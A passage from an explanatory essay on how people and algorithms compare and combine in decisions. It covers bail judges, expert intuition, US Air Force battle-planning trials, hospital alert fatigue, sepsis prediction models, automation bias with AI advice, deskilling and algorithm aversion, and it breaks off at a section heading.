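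Among the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 20 per cent made mistakes of this kind. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk between defendants. Replacing their decisions with a statistical rule would have done at least as well under a range of views about how harmful jail is. Rambachan and Ludwig offer this as a thought experiment and expect judges to keep the final say.

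The re-analysis strengthens the case against some judges, but its figure of "at least 20 per cent" also means that it could not show that most of the 25 made mistakes. Its main versions assume that only the defendant's race and age group, and whether the charge is a felony, can affect how bad a judge thinks a wrong decision would be. A judge who was deliberately lenient towards parents of young children might therefore be counted as mistaken. Jens Ludwig worked on both studies, so the re-analysis is not a fully independent check, and New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019. It is reasonable to conclude that the algorithm predicted missed appearances better than many New York judges did at the time, but how large the gain would be in a working court today is much less clear.

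### Broken legs and expert intuition

Meehl gave the standard example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Somebody who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. The formula has no input for broken legs, and past data would hardly help to create one, because so few people in the data had just broken a leg. A hospital equivalent would be a sepsis score that stays low because the patient has no fever, when the nurse knows he is taking steroids, which can suppress fever.

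However, experts may see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. An expert finds 20 real broken legs and correctly reverses the formula each time. She also reverses it in 60 cases where the special circumstance does not matter. The formula would have been right in 48 of those and wrong in 12, so she gains 32 correct predictions and loses 48. Her total falls to 784, even though she spotted every broken leg. With only 30 unnecessary reversals, she would have come out slightly ahead. Being able to overrule a formula is therefore most useful when people do it rarely. Trials that compare the person, the machine and both together can measure whether staff are selective enough to improve on the formula.

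Newer software can narrow the gap. Meehl's formulas could use only coded facts, whereas an LLM might detect the steroids if the notes mention them. It will still miss anything nobody wrote down, such as the patient's daughter saying in the corridor that he seems confused.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition is often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was often very good. To their surprise, they largely agreed about expert judgement. Intuition deserves trust when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Both conditions hold for an experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse. The first fails for long-range political forecasts, and experts in Philip Tetlock's research did no better at these than untrained newspaper readers.

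People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early-twentieth-century doctor who was proud of predicting which patients would get typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease. A bail judge never finds out whether the people she jailed would have returned to court, which makes it hard for her to learn from those decisions. The same missing data makes the algorithm hard to test.

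A professional can be skilled at one part of a job but not another. James Shanteau lists nurses and physicians among both the professions in which experts perform well and those in which they perform badly. Nurses in one neonatal intensive-care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. By questioning them about particular cases, researchers identified signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A nurse's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is skilled, because a mistaken one can feel just as convincing.

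However, intuition can be trustworthy and still be less accurate than a formula. Klein's field usually compares experts with their peers, while Kahneman's compares them with the best available model, so an experienced clinician can beat novices and still lose to the model. Regular patterns and recorded outcomes help both people and software learn. The neonatal nurses had an advantage because nobody had yet written down the signs they noticed. Once the researchers did, new nurses could learn the signs from a training programme, and presumably a formula could use them too.

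### Battle plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams built planning tools for the crews who direct air battles. In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. By his figures, staff took about 320 seconds per plan and the AI tools about 0.8 seconds, a ratio of about 400 to 1.

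Claude added that not all the machine's plans would work. The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, so catching them takes more expertise than catching absurd ones. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more flattering and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions could be true if the staff's plans also had faults, but neither account gives the staff's error rate. The official account also reports that 70 per cent of the tool's recommendations were valid, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share to over 90 per cent.

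In DASH-3, in September 2025, algorithmic tools did better than people on both quality and speed. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

The comparison favours the tools, because 97 per cent is the best tool's score and 48 per cent is for human performance in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores also overstates how good it is. If seven tools each had an 85 per cent chance of producing a viable plan for each of 30 problems, the top score would average about 93 per cent through luck alone. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average crew, or pick the best of each and test them again on new problems.

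The crews also worked under unusual handicaps. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems involving land, sea, space and cyberspace, and had put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The company behind the 97 per cent, by contrast, had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance so that its software could use them. Somebody would have to repeat that work, possibly in a hurry, whenever the data changed.

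The Air Force also judged the plans, and the experiments were part of its campaign to modernise command and control by teaming people with machines. Henley works in one of its public-affairs offices. The published accounts leave out how the judges defined "viable", how many plans they marked, whether they knew which plans came from machines, and how the other tools scored. The simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH-2, so organisers introduced its effects by hand. The result may be true despite the Air Force's stake in it, but outsiders cannot check it.

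People and machines both received about 20 pages of documents before the exercise, including tables of missile and jammer performance. The people often felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered details, while the best tools retained everything. This part of the result is easy to believe, because software that can look up any figure in the briefing has an obvious advantage under information overload. DASH-3 therefore gives fair evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat stressed people on unfamiliar problems. It provides little evidence of how the same tool would compare with an experienced crew on the work they do every week.

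### Checking the plans

Writing the options is only part of reaching a decision. If a person must check every option, then roughly

time to a decision = time to write the options + (number of options × time to check each) + time to choose.

In DASH-2, the staff took 16 minutes to write three plans, and the machine took eight seconds to write ten. If checking each plan takes two minutes, the total is 22 minutes for the staff's plans and just over 20 for the machine's. The machine writes each plan 400 times faster but saves only about two minutes overall, before anyone has chosen a plan. If the commander asks it for three plans instead of ten, the total falls to just over six minutes, so most of the benefit of fast software depends on asking it for fewer plans.

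The largest solution counts from DASH-2 are the least useful by this measure. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At two minutes per solution, a person would need ten hours to check the solutions to one problem. The software could rank the 300 and show only the top three, but it would then need a formula for what makes one plan better than another, including how to weigh the risk to a pilot against the chance of hitting the target.

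Raising the share of workable plans saves more time than lengthening the list. Someone who checks plans one at a time until she finds a workable one will need about two checks on average if 48 per cent are workable, and about one if 97 per cent are. A long list also gives less protection against error than it seems to, because a single mistake by the software, such as overlooking the weather, may affect every plan.

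Experienced people often decide without comparing a list of options. Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two the researchers had expected them to compare. A commander recognised the type of fire, imagined carrying out the first plan that came to mind, and changed it if he saw a problem. He turned to another plan only if he could not fix the first. For people who decide this way, a tool that looks for faults in their plan might be more useful than one that lists alternatives.

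Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in his team's model for developing an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting this one to a minute would reduce the total from 247 minutes to 229, a saving of about 7 per cent. Software may eventually speed up the other 12 steps too, but a commander who wants to check the result of every step will then have 13 sets of output to read.

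## Why do people ignore most computer warnings?

A commander with 13 sets of output to check will be tempted to skip some. Hospital staff already dismiss some common types of computer warning more than 90% of the time. They often have good reason, because most warnings are wrong or irrelevant, even when the software behind them is fairly accurate.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patients are developing sepsis. A warning system correctly flags 16 of them (80 per cent) and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980 (10 per cent). So 16 of its 114 warnings, or 14 per cent, are correct.

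Most of the warnings are false because the base rate, the share of patients who have the condition, is low. There are 49 patients without sepsis for every one with it, so even a small error rate among them produces more warnings than the real cases do. Reducing false warnings therefore raises the share of warnings that are correct much more than catching additional real cases does.

| Detector | True warnings | False warnings | Share that are right |
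|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 16 | about 20 | about 45% |

Whether a nurse should ignore a warning that is right 14 per cent of the time depends on what she would do in response. If the response is a treatment that makes sense only above a 30 per cent risk, and she knows nothing else about the patient, she should ignore the warning. A two-minute check of the patient is probably worth the time for a 14 per cent chance of finding sepsis. Only 4 of the 886 unflagged patients have sepsis, so a flagged patient is about 31 times as likely to have it as an unflagged one.

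Alert fatigue makes the problem worse, because a nurse who has stopped reading warnings will also miss the few she would have acted on. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) reviews 75 studies, including one in primary care that linked more alerts to higher rates of dismissal. Fatigue could explain this link, but clinics with more alerts may also have had worse ones, which staff would have dismissed anyway.

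### What an override rate measures

Staff override a warning when they dismiss it without acting on it. Researchers can easily count overrides of pop-ups in patient-record software. Xie, Liu and He (2026) point out in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that alarms on bedside monitors are a separate problem, because they come from a device measuring the patient and call for different responses.

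Clinicians override most drug alerts. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, cite a study of a decade of drug-allergy alerts in which clinicians overrode 86.3 per cent, and the rate rose over time. Alruwaili and colleagues put the rate consistently above 90 per cent for alerts about harmful drug interactions.

Hospital staff often override other pop-ups too. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals in the first half of 2023, excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts. Eleven kinds produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode eight of these at a steady average of 95 per cent, and the other three, which had suddenly become more frequent, at about the same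 rate. They overrode the remaining kinds at an average of 75 per cent.

The most frequent of the eight alerts reminds doctors to check which medicines a patient takes at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99 per cent of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished. The warning is accurate, since nobody has fully checked the list, but it goes to the doctor when the pharmacist still has to finish the check. Four of the eight alerts exist mainly to satisfy regulations.

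An alert can also get worse without anyone changing it. One of the three newer problems was a warning that a patient was not in the right kind of isolation for an infection. It began to appear far more often in April 2023, although Al Wahsh and colleagues found no fault in its logic. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and the alert no longer matched how the wards worked.

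People are often right to override warnings. Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. One clinician said that some patients' records list an opioid allergy because an opioid once made them itch, a common side effect, and that every new opioid order for them sets off a warning. Another described paracetamol allergy warnings for patients who had already taken the drug six times during the same stay.

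Researchers separate justified overrides from unjustified ones by having doctors or pharmacists read a sample of patient records. The reviewers ask whether the warning applied to this patient, whether a safer drug was available, and whether the prescriber had arranged suitable monitoring. Ideally, two people judge each case separately without knowing how the patient fared, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

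Without such a review, an override rate is weak evidence about safety. Suppose two hospitals each get 100 alerts, of which 10 are correct, and staff at both override 90 per cent of them. At the first hospital, staff accept exactly the 10 correct alerts. At the second, they accept 10 at random, so on average they act on one correct alert and miss nine.

Some overrides do end badly. Takizawa and colleagues searched a Japanese national database for reports from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned both medication and alerts. They found 66 incidents and accidents, and in 13 of them staff had bypassed an alert. These figures don't measure how often overrides end badly, because nobody files a report when an override turns out fine.

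### Why hospitals keep so many alerts

The people who approve alerts have different incentives from the people who receive them. A committee that rejects an alert may have to explain itself if a patient is later harmed, whereas a poor alert it approves takes a few seconds of a clinician's time whenever it appears. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where pop-ups about hospital patients appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or about five seconds each. That may seem trivial to a committee considering one more alert.

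One committee member in Boston said the balance leaned heavily towards "over alerting is better than under alerting". Others said that regulators might cite the hospital if somebody missed something, and that people prefer a software fix to the harder work of changing how a ward operates. An information systems staff member considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20 per cent of the time, and admitted that the hospital had "slacked a bit" in reviewing old alerts.

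This was a small study of 22 people. About 444 clinicians received a general invitation but only four agreed to take part, so the researchers approached others whom colleagues thought might be interested. The participants may have been unusually annoyed by pop-ups. Even so, they said they would tolerate false alarms for something as dangerous as sepsis, though they often named sepsis alerts as an example of unhelpful ones.

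### Two sepsis systems

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent), even though it sent alerts for 18 per cent of stays. Only about one in eight of those alerts was for a stay that involved sepsis.

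Epic reported better figures, partly because it counted sepsis cases differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he thought imprecise.

Timing was another weakness. The first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. A doctor has no use for a warning about an infection she is already treating, even if it is correct. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87 to 63 per cent when testers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent with data from before a blood culture, a test for bacteria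 in the blood.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with help from nurses and intensive-care doctors. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ damage, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

Adams and colleagues published the main study of TREWS in 2022. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), it followed 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent.

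This is encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign which alerts got a quick response. Clinicians may have responded faster when a ward had more staff, for example, and those patients would probably have had better care anyway. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. The results also do not show that TREWS detects sepsis better than Epic's model, because the Michigan study measured how well Epic's model predicted sepsis, while the TREWS study measured what happened after clinicians responded. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit for TREWS's results to the clinicians who helped design it. That is plausible, but the two systems also differed in their data, their definitions of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them.

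### What newer studies found

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 hospitals were using it at 731 sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems, with each version set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

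The new model is clearly better, but the base rate of sepsis still limits how often its flags are right. It wrongly flagged only 4 per cent of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 12 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet its flags were right more often in Oregon, 26 per cent of the time compared with 20 per cent at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

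The figures look worse to someone answering alerts one by one. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient many times. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still wrong. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. This excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

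The 2026 study did not test whether the alerts helped patients, and few studies have. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of emergency care and found that only three measured the effects of using the alerts. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 per cent under standard care. This trial is better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment than the TREWS comparison is. Two of the three studies reported better patient outcomes, but at least one of those two was not randomised.

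### Removing alerts and ranking them

The obvious remedy for too many alerts is to remove some. Takizawa and colleagues tried this at Gunma University Hospital in Japan after a survey of its doctors and dentists, only a quarter of whom replied. Of the doctors who answered, 81 per cent said there were too many alerts, and 55 per cent admitted sometimes dismissing them without looking at the content.

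At the start of 2022 the hospital turned off two prescription alerts. One appeared when a drug was on a list of powerful drugs, and the other when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, which would reduce the hospital's payment. The researchers estimated from prescription records that this removed about 13,000 interruptions a month. They then used an interrupted time series to compare the 12 monthly figures before the change with the 12 after it, looking for a sudden jump and a change in slope.

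Their summary states that prescribing did not change significantly, but their detailed results include two statistically significant changes. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs jumped by about half a percentage point, and the share with powerful drugs began to fall by about 0.1 percentage points a month relative to its earlier trend. The old alert may have discouraged a few long prescriptions, which would explain the jump. But Covid-19 disrupted the hospital during the same period, and the study had no comparison hospital, so either change could have had another cause.

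Even a true null result would suggest only that most of the removed alerts had not been changing what doctors prescribed. That is a good argument against keeping them, but it would not rule out a rare, serious harm. If one in 10,000 of the removed alerts had prevented a dangerous mistake, the hospital would now have about one more such mistake a month, and no graph of overall prescribing would reveal it. The researchers observed no harm linked to the change. The purpose of removing alerts was to get doctors to pay more attention to the remaining ones, but the researchers could not measure whether this happened because the hospital's software did not track alerts.

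A hospital can also rank alerts by severity, so that only the most serious ones interrupt. The Boston clinicians wanted this, and an AI tool in Kenyan clinics limits its interruptions in a similar way. Suppose the 30 highest-scoring of the 114 sepsis warnings in the first example include 12 of the 16 real cases. If only those 30 interrupt the nurse, 40 per cent of her interruptions will be for real cases, instead of 14 per cent. The other 84 patients, including four with sepsis, go on a list for someone to review later.

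Ranking therefore helps only if the scores separate the urgent cases from the rest and somebody reads the list. Wong and colleagues suggest in their 2026 study using Epic's score for such a watch list, because a flag is more useful as a prediction about the whole hospital stay than about the next few hours. The hospital still has to decide how many of the four patients it is willing to leave waiting to spare the nurse 84 interruptions. It also has to consider that a nurse who finds her alerts right more often may become more willing to follow a wrong one.

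## Why do people follow computer advice that is wrong?

A nurse whose sepsis alerts are usually right has good reason to act on the next one, but eventually one will be wrong. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as giving antibiotics to a patient without sepsis because the software recommended them, and errors of omission, such as overlooking sepsis in a patient whose score stayed low. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine.

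Errors of omission are harder to guard against because there is no alert to question. To catch one, the nurse would have to examine patients the software hasn't flagged, and the hospital bought the software partly to spare her that work.

### The cost of checking

People often skip checks because checking takes effort and usually changes nothing. The effort can be put into a formula:

time spent checking per error caught = time per check / (share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors that a check catches).

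Suppose a nurse takes five minutes to check a tool's output and catches 80 per cent of errors. If a quarter of the outputs are wrong, she spends 25 minutes checking for each error she catches. If only one in 100 is wrong, she spends 625 minutes, or more than ten hours. A good record is therefore a sound reason to check less. Time pressure strengthens that reason, because another patient may be getting worse while she checks. But she cannot tell from the tool's average record whether the output in front of her is wrong.

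Some kinds of advice take longer to check than others. If software marks a spot on a scan, a doctor can check it by looking at the spot. If an LLM suggests a diagnosis for a complicated patient, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. A doctor who needs ten minutes to make the diagnosis and ten to check the LLM's saves time only by skipping the check. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the idea.

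### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* why people are bad at supervising reliable machines. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where automatic control had left operators to watch for faults and take over when they occurred. Studies of attention had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. People therefore monitor a machine less well when it is more reliable, because they have less to see.

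Operators may also be unable to tell whether the computer's decisions are right. A company installs a computer because it makes some decisions better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. For example, a nurse cannot repeat a calculation that combines dozens of readings, so she can judge only whether the result looks reasonable.

People lose skills they do not practise, yet operators have to take over when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. She relied on industrial examples and earlier research rather than her own experiments, but later experiments on medical software fit her account fairly well.

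### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists placed each image in a category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives these results:

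| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the software's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three groups did about equally well. A hospital that looked only at routine results could therefore conclude that its newest radiologists were as good as its best, and discover the difference only when the software was wrong.

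The size of the drop can't be applied to ordinary screening, because nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Correct suggestions presumably also helped the radiologists, so the drop overstates how much worse they did with bad advice than they would have done with none. But radiologists might trust a real product more if it made fewer mistakes, and might then question its rare mistakes even less.

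An eye-tracking study tested errors of omission more directly. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. This study was also small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it compared the readers with their own unaided performance. The result suggests that people can take the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is there.

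People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser who seems knowledgeable. Faulty software can mislead more doctors than one mistaken colleague, though, because hundreds of hospitals may use it.

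### Doctors with a faulty chatbot

Training people to be critical of AI is an obvious defence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial, held in Pakistan in mid-2025, of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

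The doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set averaged 73.3 per cent. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the faulty set contained no error. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the doctors with the faulty set got about 62 per cent of the altered ones right, which is much worse than 90.5 per cent but still more than half. In some of those cases they may have been right because they had not looked at the advice.

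Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show whether it helped. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. In a later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing doctors cues about the model's likely accuracy raised their scores by 7.6 percentage points.

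Errors that researchers write may be more or less convincing than a model's own. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, avoided this problem by using mistakes that OpenAI's o1 model made unprompted. They asked 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital to each diagnose five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with the model's ten suggestions. When the model had missed the right diagnosis, the doctors often did no better than before, and some did worse, apparently because a plausible suggestion had replaced a better first idea. Across all the cases, the suggestions significantly helped the less experienced doctors but not the specialists. If the mammogram results apply here too, the less experienced doctors, who gain most from such a tool, are also the most easily misled by it.

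### Surrender and the 30-second limit

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared people with and without access to an AI in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments used seven short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

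In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer incorrectly, although they consulted it only about half the time. Access also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers 73.2 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept the AI's answer without thinking critically about it.

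The 73.2 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have thought of its wrong answer anyway, so some who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If people had used it the same way however often it was wrong, access would have lowered their overall accuracy only if it was wrong on more than about 64 per cent of the puzzles. Following it was a fairly good policy for low-stakes puzzles, but it could be a terrible one for a doctor if a single wrong answer does more harm than several right ones do good.

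In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as participants without the limit (72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent). But they were much less likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves. They did so 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.7 per cent across all the experiments. Shaw and Nave also report a pooled analysis in which time pressure increased surrender. That analysis appears to compare following the chatbot with correctly overruling it, so the result could come from the drop in correct answers even if people were no more willing to follow.

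Time pressure also cut the accuracy of people working alone from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Regular users of the chatbot still solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles within 30 seconds when it was right, but only 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. People in a hurry therefore had more to gain from good advice but were less able to recover from bad advice.

### Losing the skill to disagree

To reject a wrong recommendation and find a better answer, a person must be able to do the task unaided. Bainbridge worried that people lose this ability when a machine does the task every day. The main direct evidence in medicine is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, the only such study Sánchez found. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

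The researchers studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

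The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Different patients may have come in during the later months, or the doctors may have used the AI for only some kinds of patient. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for the rest. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have got used to its prompts and looked less carefully without them, rather than lost any skill. That habit might be easier to reverse.

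The AI could still be worth buying despite a loss of this size. In two randomised trials elsewhere, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If a gain in that range and the Polish loss both applied at one hospital, it would detect adenomas in more patients overall once it used the AI for more than about 30 to 40 per cent of its colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because detection rates varied a lot between the hospitals. Patients would still be worse off when the software was out of service, or if their doctor moved to a clinic without it.

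### Rejecting advice that is right

People also sometimes reject computer advice that is right. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, participants chose whether to bet their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

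In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this "algorithm appreciation". The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did.

Aversion to computer advice seems to be common among experts. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reported in August 2026 that roughly 75 per cent of studies had found it, and that it was strongest among highly trained people, including physicians. This is a share of studies, not people, so it does not show how often a typical doctor rejects good advice.

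The two findings are compatible if people respond to the errors they can see. A nurse whose alerts are wrong six times out of seven finds this out at the bedside within minutes. A doctor who accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis from an LLM may not find out for months, if ever. The same person could therefore dismiss nearly every pop-up and still follow a chatbot too readily. People are probably also better at resisting wrong advice when they have their own answer to compare it with. An experienced radiologist has her own judgement, while a beginner may have little more than a guess.

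People who see a computer make errors sometimes become more selective about its advice instead of rejecting all of it. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a small lottery, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent compared with 87.6). One likely reason they became more selective is that anyone who doubts the answer to a puzzle can check it with a little arithmetic. Nobody can check a forecast until the event happens, so someone who has seen a forecasting model fail can only trust all its forecasts less.

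## When does a person with an AI do better than either alone?

Someone who learns to reject a computer's wrong answers and keep its right ones will do better with the computer than without it, but may still do worse than the computer alone. Suppose a nurse correctly judges 70 out of 100 patients by herself, sepsis software gets 85 right, and the nurse with the software gets 80 right. She gets ten more right with the software than without it, which is augmentation. But the pair gets five fewer right than the software alone, so there is no complementarity.

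The right comparison depends on what the hospital could do instead. If the law requires a nurse to decide, the software is worth having, because the nurse makes 80 correct judgements with it and 70 without it. If the hospital could let the software decide alone, keeping the nurse would mean five fewer correct judgements. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that many studies look at augmentation (whether the pair beats the human alone), while people discussing the potential of human-AI teams usually assume that the pair will beat both of its members.

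### What 106 experiments found

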